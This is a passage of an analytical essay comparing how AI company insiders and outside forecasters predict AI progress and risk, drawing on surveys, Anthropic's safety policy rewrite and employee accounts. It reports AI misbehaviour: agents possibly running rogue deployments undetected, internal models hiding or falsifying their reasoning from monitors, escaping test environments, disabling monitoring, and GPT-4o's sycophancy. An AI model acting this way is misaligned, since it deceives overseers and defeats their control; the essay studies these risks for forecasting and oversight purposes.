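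If the insiders are right, the people who run banks, power grids and water systems need their forecast most, but they learned of it from a news story. According to Curi, the companies' planning concentrates on educating members of Congress, because executives want to influence the laws that would follow a catastrophe. That could help the country respond, but it does little to stop the attack. This warning is therefore less likely than most to prevent what it predicts, which makes the forecast easier to check against what happens.

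Cotra made a narrower forecast at the end of August 2026. She thought that within six months, or by around the end of February 2027, frontier agents would probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment", in which they keep running inside an AI company without its permission or knowledge. Her forecast could come true without anyone being harmed, because it concerns only what agents will be able to do. It could also be hard to check, because agents good enough at this would leave little evidence for the company to find.

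## Insiders compared with outside forecasters

Cotra, like most people who publish AI forecasts, made her forecast from outside the AI companies. Company staff can see unreleased models and private test results, so they ought to forecast better. The size of their advantage depends on how much their private information adds to what outsiders already know, and on whether they make mistakes that outsiders avoid.

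### What a job at an AI company adds

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, compared having the private information that normally comes with a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic with learning things about AI earlier than he otherwise would. His best guess was that the private information would be as useful as learning things 2.5 months early. The company staff he had asked gave a similar median answer.

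This is one informed guess, and Shlegeris isn't very sure of it. He often talks to company researchers and hears industry rumors, so the same job would probably teach a regulator or a biosecurity expert much more than it would teach him. He was also judging how useful the information would be for making AI go well, not how much it would improve a forecast.

Shlegeris thinks the most important private information is about safety practice. Staff know much more than outsiders about how their company trains models to behave well, what tends to go wrong and how the company fixes it. This knowledge should especially help them forecast risk. Some employees he knows have moderately changed their views on misalignment after seeing inside information, but others say it made little difference.

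Shlegeris ranks knowledge of model capabilities second. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after finishing its pretraining, the phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. It kept o1, an early model that reasons at length before answering, secret for about ten months. But he thinks competition now pushes companies to release models soon after finishing them. Even when Anthropic held back a model called Mythos in 2026, it published the model's test results about a month after staff began using it.

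Shlegeris considers secret algorithms the least important, with a few exceptions. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the "Chinchilla" scaling results before Google DeepMind published them. These results show how to divide computing power between making a model bigger and training it on more text, and they would have helped outsiders predict progress. He also thinks OpenAI's staff learned early that scaling up one kind of training for agents wouldn't produce massive gains by itself. Knowing this would have made an outsider's forecast more cautious, so inside information doesn't always point towards faster progress.

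Insiders can be badly surprised too. According to Shlegeris, ChatGPT's impact seems to have surprised everyone, including the people who worked on it. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model was much better than most people at American AI companies seem to have expected. He has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its rivals already knew the training method behind o1. Much of what these insiders misjudged was outside their own company, such as the public's reaction or what competitors knew or could build, and access to internal data didn't help with that.

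One reader who replied to Shlegeris on LessWrong wrote that people inside a company work on ideas years before anyone knows whether they will succeed, which would give insiders a much longer lead than 2.5 months, though many of those ideas fail. Another suggested that employees who believe they hold the secret to some ability may ignore outside research on it.

A 2.5-month lead would matter a lot for some forecasts and hardly at all for others. As a rough model, suppose a forecaster's typical error grows with the square root of the time until the outcome, as it would if surprises were independent and came at a steady rate. Inside information would then have the same effect as making the forecast 2.5 months later.

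| Time until the outcome | How much a 2.5-month lead reduces the typical error |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 59% |
| 6 months | 24% |
| 1 year | 11% |
| 5 years | 2% |

If insiders also tend to make the same errors more often than outsiders do, as in the earlier example of 20 insiders and 20 outsiders, their average forecast would be more accurate than the outsiders' only on questions that resolve within about four months. Private information could therefore help a company greatly in predicting its next model but give it little advantage in predicting events in 2030.

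Shlegeris expects insiders' lead over outsiders to shrink in the near term as competition speeds up releases. But it could grow much larger if one company pulls ahead of its competitors, for example because its models speed up its own research. A company confident that it is ahead has less reason to release its best models and could keep them for internal use. Rumors might also stop. Companies may sell more finished products, which reveal less about the underlying models.

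The same delay would also put outsiders further behind if progress became faster. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every seven months, a model 2.5 months ahead of today's can handle tasks about 28% longer. If it doubles every four months, the difference is 54%. At that faster rate, if a company kept its best model to itself for seven months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, its staff would have a model that could handle tasks more than three times as long as any public model could.

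### Outsiders' forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scored a survey in which 421 people forecast what would happen in 2025. Most were fairly junior, had some experience in AI and expected rapid progress. Epoch AI didn't report separate results for company staff, so the survey shows how well a mostly public crowd can do but not whether insiders would have done better.

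| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 matches human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

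The median forecasts were almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath and fairly close for SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, but the Cybench forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Of the few dozen respondents who explained their reasoning, some hadn't extrapolated the existing trend, and many thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

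Secrecy can make outsiders' forecasts worse even when companies publish the result, because outsiders have to guess beforehand whether they will. A company could remove this source of error by promising to publish its score on a particular test, whatever the result.

The FrontierMath forecasts show how much one disclosure can help. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, up from a previous best of 2%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it. OpenAI employees who already knew the score could have made the same correction earlier. But the score came from OpenAI's own test. When Epoch AI tested o3, the best score was about 19%, so OpenAI's higher figure may have contributed to the overestimate.

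Respondents did worse on questions about risk. They forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gives its own models. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering "50%" every time, but three related questions are too few to prove much. OpenAI also treated its models as risky in biology partly as a precaution, so respondents may have misjudged the company's caution as well as its models. A fourth question, on persuasion, has no score because OpenAI dropped that category.

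The biggest surprise was revenue. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. This was partly because the survey gave respondents an old figure for OpenAI. The current one, which the companies' finance departments knew, would have raised the starting point from $4.7 billion to about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct starting point gives $19.2 billion, so better data would have closed only about a fifth of the gap. Respondents mostly underestimated how fast revenue would grow.

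Respondents were also too confident about revenue. They could give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five tests, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, which is fairly good calibration, but on revenue only 58% did.

### Experts, superforecasters and company leaders

Outsiders have often underestimated AI progress over longer periods. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned AI forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. Prieto (2023) found in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* that the forecasters had underestimated progress on AI tests but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of publications.

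The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, held a larger tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. They were either experts in subjects such as AI and biosecurity or superforecasters, people who had been exceptionally accurate in earlier tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) scored the first 38 questions with known answers. Four concerned AI test results, including whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average, the experts gave a 24.6% probability to the outcomes that happened on these four questions, and the superforecasters gave 9.7%. For the Olympiad gold, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

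This suggests that knowing the field helped, even though most of what the experts knew was probably public. Private information might have helped further. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in the same year as the tournament, so some of its staff probably had evidence that would have raised these forecasts.

Across all 38 questions, which also covered topics such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple program that extended the current trend. Those who did well on these questions gave about the same estimates of long-term catastrophic risk as those who did badly. So even if company staff predicted test scores very accurately, that would be weak evidence that their estimates of catastrophic risk were right.

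Experts on a risk can also underestimate how quickly AI is approaching it. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published forecasts by 46 biosecurity experts and 22 skilled forecasters. Most of the experts expected AI to reach a key virology threshold in 2030 or later, but models had already reached it in early 2025.

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which regularly collects forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results from 339 experts. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd, a LEAP panelist who writes about AI, reports that AI had reached 94% by September 2026. The median expert also gave AI a 60% chance of solving,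 or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of these seven famous mathematics problems in September 2026.

The panel's median forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, was a score of 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

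One LEAP survey shows unusually clearly what insiders could have added. From 20 April to 11 May 2026, experts and superforecasters predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The best published result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos, which Anthropic's staff had been using since before the survey began. Those staff had good reason to expect the record to rise well before December, even if they didn't know METR's figure.

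Company leaders have generally predicted faster progress than the panel. In January 2025, for example, Amodei said AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. The institute first reported that experts gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario resembling some of the leaders' predictions. It later corrected the wording, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, because it had asked panelists what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030. A panelist could expect 23% of the panel to choose it and still be nearly certain that it wouldn't be the most popular choice.

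Todd compared several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He estimated that someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done fairly well. This is one commentator's informal scoring, and leaders make many vague statements, so the result depends on which ones he counted.

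The leaders' advantage may also have little to do with secrets. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, predicted extremely rapid progress. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as it described. The project worked outside the companies, although Kokotajlo had previously been at OpenAI.

Company leaders also disagree with each other. The Forecasting Research Institute quotes Elon Musk, who leads xAI, writing in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, thought AGI might be five to ten years away. The two may have been predicting different things, and each saw mainly his own company's data, but their predictions should have been closer if private data settled the question.

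### Company staff in expert surveys

Of the 76 industry experts on LEAP's original panel, 20 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The Forecasting Research Institute compared industry experts, computer scientists, economists and policy experts with each other, and found statistically significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about 20. Industry experts didn't systematically expect faster progress than the other groups.

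This doesn't show that staff at frontier AI companies think like everyone else. If the 20 employees gave answers 10 percentage points higher than the other 56 industry experts, the average for the whole industry group would rise by only 2.6 points, which would be hard to detect when experts disagree this much.

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues recruited 27 people from companies that develop or apply advanced AI models. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they answered the same questions as 69 economists, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The main results combine the industry and policy groups as "AI experts", so they don't show the company staff's forecasts separately.

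The median forecast for annual US economic growth in the years to 2030 was between 2.4% and 2.5% in every group. The groups differed more when the researchers asked them to assume that AI would surpass humans at most tasks by 2030. In that scenario, AI experts expected growth of 5.3% by 2050, while economists expected 3.5%. Knowing about an unreleased model wouldn't help much with this forecast, because the forecasters were already assuming very capable AI and had to predict how the economy would respond, which economists may well know more about than AI experts.

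Only about 3% of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, so the company staff who took part may not be typical. It is also too early to know whose forecasts for 2030 and 2050 are right.

A more basic problem with using either survey to measure the value of secrets is that employees answering an outsider's questions may leave out confidential information, or give a less revealing number than the one they believe. The surveys can therefore show whether people who work at AI companies see the future differently, but not how well those people would forecast if they freely used everything they knew.

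### Forecasts that companies commissioned

Companies have sometimes asked outsiders to forecast for them. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI recruited expert forecasters to predict how its choices about the release would affect "acceleration risk", the danger that the release would push companies to race and cut corners on safety. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing the release more quietly would each reduce the risk, according to the safety document that accompanied the model.

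OpenAI released the model without waiting the extra six months, so nobody can know what the delay would have done. It published the direction of the forecasts but not the probabilities, so outsiders can't score them. Events suggest that the question came late, because the race was already under way. Google had announced its Bard chatbot in February 2023 in response to ChatGPT, even though OpenAI had released ChatGPT fairly quietly the previous November.

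In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024), Google DeepMind tested its Gemini models for skills such as persuasion, hacking and spreading copies of themselves. The company also commissioned professional forecasters to predict when AI would get high scores on these tests, which made the forecasts easier to check. The median dates ranged from 2025 to 2029, depending on the skill.

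For hacking, dates near the end of that range now look much too late. Scores on Cybench reached 82% in 2025, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But neither was one of the Google DeepMind tests the forecasters were asked about. Scoring the forecasts properly would require knowing when a model first passed each of those tests.

Google DeepMind's approach has an advantage over an ordinary survey because the company chose tests that mattered to its own safety decisions and published the forecasts, which readers could later compare with what happened. Outsiders brought different experience to the company's questions. Companies could repeat the exercise for each new model at little cost.

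### The missing study

Nobody seems to have published a study that scores insiders and outsiders on the same AI questions, answered at the same time, with the insiders free to use what they know. LEAP could provide part of this comparison, since company staff and outsiders on its panel already answer identical questions and the institute plans to compare the accuracy of expert groups as the answers become known. It would not solve the problem of employees being unable to use confidential information.

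A company could solve this by letting its employees submit forecasts anonymously to an independent organization, which would keep them sealed until the outcomes are known. At the same time, the organization would recruit skilled outside forecasters and randomly choose half of them to see the company's private evidence under a confidentiality agreement. The rest would use only public information.

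If the briefed outsiders forecast better than the unbriefed ones, the private evidence must have helped, because the outsiders who saw it were chosen at random. Comparing the briefed outsiders with the employees would show whether working at the company improves forecasts further, for example through experience with its models, or makes them worse, for example through pressure to be optimistic. Researchers have made a related comparison between intelligence analysts with access to secrets and forecasters who relied on public sources.

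The questions should resolve after different lengths of time. If inside access is like seeing 2.5 months ahead, briefed outsiders should do much better on questions that resolve in three months but only slightly better on those that resolve in a year. The researchers should also score each group's average forecast, which would reveal errors that its members share.

Serious harms are too rare for such a study to score many forecasts of them. Participants could instead forecast how many times agents will escape a test environment in the next quarter, or whether the company will find that a model has disabled its monitoring. Insiders should have their largest advantage on these questions, because they know about incidents that the company hasn't published. The company would also have to let the independent organization check its incident records. Otherwise, the company would again be grading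 its own forecasts.

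## What employees say about judging risk inside a company

Until someone runs such a study, much of the evidence on whether working at a company distorts people's forecasts comes from employees. They know what colleagues said in meetings and which warnings led to no action. But they have jobs, shares and reputations to protect, and some have grievances, so it matters who is speaking and what they want.

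### Pressure on a company's findings

The most detailed account comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety framework. He published *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) in February 2026, on the day the new version came out. He helped METR develop the idea of such frameworks in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025.

The old framework attached safeguards to each capability threshold. Staff generally understood that if a model crossed either of two high thresholds, one for biological and chemical weapons and one for AI research, Anthropic would have to protect it from theft by state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought a model could well cross them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it to a similar degree.

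Declaring a threshold crossed would therefore have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky also thought it would do the public little good, because rivals would carry on. As a result, he writes, risk assessment felt "subject to distortive pressure". He felt strong pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. When a reader challenged him, he explained that he meant psychological pressure, like people's reluctance to admit a mistake, rather than pressure from executives.

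A simple example shows how the consequences of a finding can make it harder to report honestly. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model with weak safeguards would do 100 units of harm, and that declaring the threshold crossed prevents this harm but has a downside of its own. If the downside is 10 units, because the company only has to add some filters, declaring is worthwhile once there is a 10% chance that the model has crossed. If it is 80, because the company has to stop work, the chance must be at least 80%. If it is 120, declaring is not worthwhile even when the model has certainly crossed.

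Those rules may be sensible for deciding whether to pause, but they are a bad way to decide what to report. Under a binding framework, the same statement both reports the risk and determines whether the company pauses. An employee who sees a 60% chance that the model has crossed the threshold, but thinks a pause would be a mistake, can't report that estimate without triggering the pause.

Staff can change the findings without lying. Suppose a test gives an alarming result for 80% of models that have crossed a threshold and 20% of those that haven't. Staff accept every reassuring result but repeat the test after every alarming one, and they report a crossing only if the second run is also alarming. If the two runs are independent, staff catch 64% of the models that have crossed, down from 80%. False alarms also fall, from 20% to 4%, so repeating the test looks like good science.

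Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year, and an account of distorted findings helps justify it. One reader pointed out that he also stands to gain financially, through his marriage, from Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. But few companies would want an employee to write this about their risk assessments. His post is good evidence that he felt pressure, but it gives no example of a finding that the pressure changed.

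On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. The pressure could have influenced that judgment. To its credit, Anthropic didn't rely on it alone, and published a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work.

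Binding commitments create this pressure, and would do so even if nobody outside Anthropic knew about them. Publicity probably makes it stronger, since leaders can quietly waive a private rule but look bad if they waive a public one. Karnofsky still wants the company to publish regular risk reports that describe the risk, whatever it is, without the findings triggering automatic consequences.

He also found that writing for publication improved Anthropic's own understanding. When the company strengthened its safeguards in 2025, he worked on a report explaining to the board and the public why they were good enough. Writing it brought together information from many sources and showed staff where the safeguards were weakest. Since then, when someone has proposed changing a safeguard, colleagues have often objected that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

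### Whether looser commitments help

Karnofsky concedes that flexible policies leave more room for motivated reasoning, in which people argue their way to the conclusion they want. His critics give this problem more weight than he does. One wrote on LessWrong that if the prospect of a pause tempts staff to misstate the risk, this casts doubt on Anthropic's ability to govern itself. Removing the commitment to pause takes away one temptation, but Anthropic still wants to sell its models, and the conflict between sales and safety will grow as the models become more powerful. Without the commitment, the critic added, the company is free to release really unsafe models.

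Karnofsky and this critic could both be right, because Karnofsky is mainly worried about whether the company's findings are accurate, and the critic about what the company does with them. A company that doesn't have to stop may admit more readily that its model is dangerous, and then release it anyway. The motivated reasoning may also shift to whether a model's benefits justify its risks. Anthropic now explains its answer to that question in its risk reports, but the explanation is harder to check than a test result. Another reader noticed that the policy doesn't require the company's leaders to base their decision on it.

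Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 fits both views. The research threshold it said it had met closely resembles the high one that had troubled Karnofsky. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, note that the company had defined the old threshold in nearly the same way. Under the old framework, meeting it would have implied a pause unless Anthropic had the required security. The new framework let the company keep working after announcing, based partly on a forecast, that it had met the threshold. Nobody can know whether Anthropic would have reached the same finding if meeting the threshold had still implied a pause.

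The old commitments were also less binding than they looked. Williams and Freund point out that an escape clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic had used the clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its own model added little risk, even when it added a lot.

A company can also relax a commitment that turns out to be too demanding, without anyone having to distort a finding. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied its stronger security standard, it amended a footnote on which thieves the standard had to stop. The footnote had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control, and the new version excluded sophisticated insiders generally. Anthropic called this a minor revision. According to Karnofsky, some people had believed the company was aiming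 to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorized access, which he considers unrealistic in the time it had.

In the discussion of Karnofsky's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, gives an example of insiders being overconfident. He writes that many Anthropic employees told him the company was on track to withstand state-backed hackers, which he considered unachievable. He says they dismissed his doubts, in some cases because he lacked credentials in computer security, and he suspects they were in a "weird filter bubble".

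Karnofsky now also says the goal was not close to achievable. He had doubts about the goal even before he joined Anthropic, but he assumed that companies knew better than he did what they could achieve. This is one of the few cases where an outsider seems to have forecast better than a company's own staff about the company itself. The evidence is mostly Habryka's memory of private conversations, though, and he is a longstanding critic of Anthropic.

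### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt off

Employees can also notice a problem and fail to change the company's decision. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By 27 April OpenAI could see something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

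OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update had done well on the company's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' concerns because of the positive signals from users. It now says this was the wrong call.

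None of the testers explicitly flagged the sycophancy problem during the hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this work had produced a test that a model had to pass before launch. As in the hidden-profile experiments, the relevant information was spread across different people.

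The good measurements should have reassured OpenAI much less than they did. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one update in ten has a serious behavior problem, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad updates and 20% of the good ones. The testers' unease then raises the chance of a problem from 10% to 31%. Suppose also that good updates do well on the standard tests 95% of the time. If the tests detect this kind of problem, so that bad updates do well only 10% of the time, a good result lowers the chance to about 4%. If the tests hardly measure it, and bad updates do well 70% of the time, a good result lowers the chance only to 25%.

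The user trial may have been misleading, because people tend to like flattery. OpenAI believes it caused part of the problem by training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The trial then judged the model partly by the same kind of rating.

OpenAI wrote this account of its own failure after users had already seen the problem, so it had little to gain by denying the problem, but it had a reason to describe the decision as an honest misjudgment of the evidence. Its staff initially gave somewhat different explanations. According to Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI*, one model designer blamed unintended effects of the model's standing instructions, while the head of model behavior said the company hadn't used feedback with enough nuance.

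The company promised to block future launches over behavior problems, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the measurements look good. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try certain updates early, which would have been a useful check here, since wider use revealed within days what the internal review had missed. But a company can't rely on finding every mistake after launch, because a stolen model or a recipe for a weapon is much harder to withdraw than a harmful personality.

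### Dissent at Anthropic and OpenAI in November 2026

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios investigation published on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed they could be released safely.

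Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, but others aren't convinced and say the companies should stop training new models entirely. People at the companies have also debated deploying future frontier models only internally. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, and several felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are.

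An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Anthropic had already delayed the first phase of training for a recent model to improve security. The spokespeople described what their companies are doing about the risk, but didn't say whether executives think it is as high as the worried employees do.

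This much disagreement among employees suggests that they are not caught in groupthink. Janis thought that members of a group with groupthink would keep their doubts quiet and believe that everyone agreed, whereas these employees know that their colleagues are divided. But a small group of executives makes the decisions, and they could still be suppressing doubts among themselves.

The employees' complaint could reflect several problems. Executives may never hear the warnings, perhaps because managers soften them before passing them on. They may hear the warnings but think the risk is lower. Or they may agree about the risk but go ahead because they expect a rival to do so anyway. Better internal communication would fix the first problem, and outside forecasters could help with the second. Neither would do much about the third, because a more accurate forecast wouldn't change the decision.

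Executives do seem to hear some of it. Mills notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised his own chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment research publicly quoted Dario Amodei's warning that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. Executives who say such things in public aren't obviously out of touch, though a company gives up much less by issuing a warning than by delaying a product. The delay at Anthropic is stronger evidence that safety concerns sometimes change decisions.

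Two dozen sources give little idea of how common these views are, though that is a lot for a news story. If 5,000 people at the two companies know enough to have an opinion and 2% of them are this worried, that is 100 people, about four times as many as Mills needed. Worried people may also be more willing to talk to a reporter, which could have affected the catastrophe forecasts that Axios reported in October too. Some of the sources work outside the companies. Some may also have contributed to both stories, so the stories shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

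Because the sources are anonymous, readers also can't tell what each one had seen or stood to gain. A safety researcher who has watched a model escape its test environment is a better witness than a salesperson who has heard about it from a colleague. But anonymity lets people say things that might otherwise get them fired.

If one of the claims is true, insiders may be losing part of their advantage as forecasters. Researchers have long monitored models by reading the reasoning that models write out before answering. According to Mills' sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading version of it. If so, employees can misjudge what a model would do even when they have full access to it.

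### How employees can object

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier AI companies signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), an open letter about how few ways they had to raise concerns. They wrote that the companies knew much that the public didn't about their models' abilities, the adequacy of their safeguards and the level of risk. They said broad confidentiality agreements stopped employees from raising concerns with anyone but the companies. They also said ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, because those laws focus on illegal acts and many of the risks weren't yet regulated.

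Eleven of the 13 signatories had worked at OpenAI or still did. Five listed a current job at a frontier AI company. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name, and the other four, all at OpenAI, signed anonymously. Their anonymity fits the letter's claim that some signatories feared retaliation, but it also means readers couldn't check what those four knew.

The signatories asked companies not to punish or forbid criticism about risk, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also wanted an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. They asked companies not to retaliate against employees who publicly shared confidential information about risk after such processes had failed.

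Anthropic's current policy grants some of this. Employees can report suspected breaches of its safety framework anonymously and choose between at least two recipients. Complaints about the officer in charge of the framework go to at least one board member. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including unfounded ones. Anthropic also promises to protect employees from retaliation for reporting, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. In March 2026 it published expanded reporting rules, with a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

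Anthropic also lists less formal ways to raise concerns: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum where staff can suggest safety improvements. Drew reports in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that OpenAI has updated its whistleblower policy, following similar steps by Anthropic.

A channel for reporting breaches isn't much use to someone who disagrees with a forecast. An employee who thinks the chance of a serious incident is 20%, when the official estimate implies 2%, hasn't found a breach to report. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that Anthropic's policy on breaches of its framework isn't a complete whistleblowing policy. The rewrite of the framework may have narrowed the channel further, because the new version has fewer binding commitments to breach.

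Anthropic's internal review of its risk reports is better suited to such disagreements. Staff look for weaknesses in each draft, and their feedback goes to the chief executive and the officer in charge of the framework, who usually make the final decision. These two then pass the feedback on to the board and to the trust that helps oversee the company, so a dissenting forecast can reach people above the chief executive, though usually only after the decision. However, the board and the trust must approve the risk report themselves if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that its own models add little to the risk from everyone else's.

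Employees can also threaten to leave. One commenter on Karnofsky's post, who appears to work at Anthropic, expected a dozen people to quit and blow the whistle if the company hid bad evidence to avoid regulation. The commenter knew of no case where the company had withheld important evidence of this kind, except for reasons such as protecting competitive secrets or preventing misuse. The commenter also recalled at least one reassuring result that the company had withheld for similar reasons. The threat of resignations could deter deliberate concealment, but it would not correct a mistaken forecast that the staff believe.

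Nobody seems to have recorded what probabilities these employees had in mind beforehand. The GPT-4o testers said the model felt off, Karnofsky described pressure, and Mills' sources said models were too dangerous to release. Without numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the worried employees forecast better than the executives who overruled them, or how often similar worries didn't come true. A company could start to find out by asking its testers before each launch how likely the company is to withdraw the model within a month.

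## What disclosure can cost: leaks, rivals and lawsuits

If a company starts asking its testers for probabilities, it will have a document that an employee can leak, a rival can study and a court can demand. The case for secrecy rests on drawbacks like these, some of them serious.

How much disclosure could hurt a company depends on what it discloses. It could publish only the forecast, such as a 20% chance that its next model will cross a capability threshold by June. It could add its reasoning, including which tests it trusts and which safeguards it doubts. Or it could release the underlying data, such as training results, test records and incident logs. Good reasons for withholding the data may not justify withholding the forecast.

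### The planning date in Aschenbrenner's document

In the spring of 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers for allegedly leaking information, according to Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. One of them was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on keeping future AI systems under control. He gave his side that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

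Aschenbrenner said that in 2023 he wrote a document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI, and sent it to three outside researchers for comments, as he said colleagues often did at the time. He had removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and the researchers couldn't open a link to internal slides. When he asked what in the document was confidential, OpenAI singled out one line, which mentioned planning for AGI by 2027–2028 without a timetable for preparedness.

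If this is right, the secret was a capability forecast that OpenAI had already more or less published. A couple of months before he wrote the document, the company had announced a four-year planning horizon for its work on controlling such systems.

Aschenbrenner and OpenAI disagree about why he lost his job. He had also written a memo calling OpenAI's security far too weak to stop foreign spies. He gave it to board members after a security breach and received a formal warning for this. He says OpenAI later told him that the warning was why it fired him over the document instead of only warning him. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the concerns he raised "did not lead to his separation", according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment for Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for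 raising security concerns to board*, so the detailed account comes only from Aschenbrenner.

There is still a reasonable case for a strict rule. Even a document about safety originally mentioned, alongside the forecast, a future computing cluster, which would have interested a rival. Aschenbrenner says he removed the mention of the cluster, but a company with thousands of employees can't count on all of them to be that careful.

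A breach at OpenAI shows that the danger of leaks is real. In early 2023 a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told the staff that April but didn't tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual and no customer data had been stolen.

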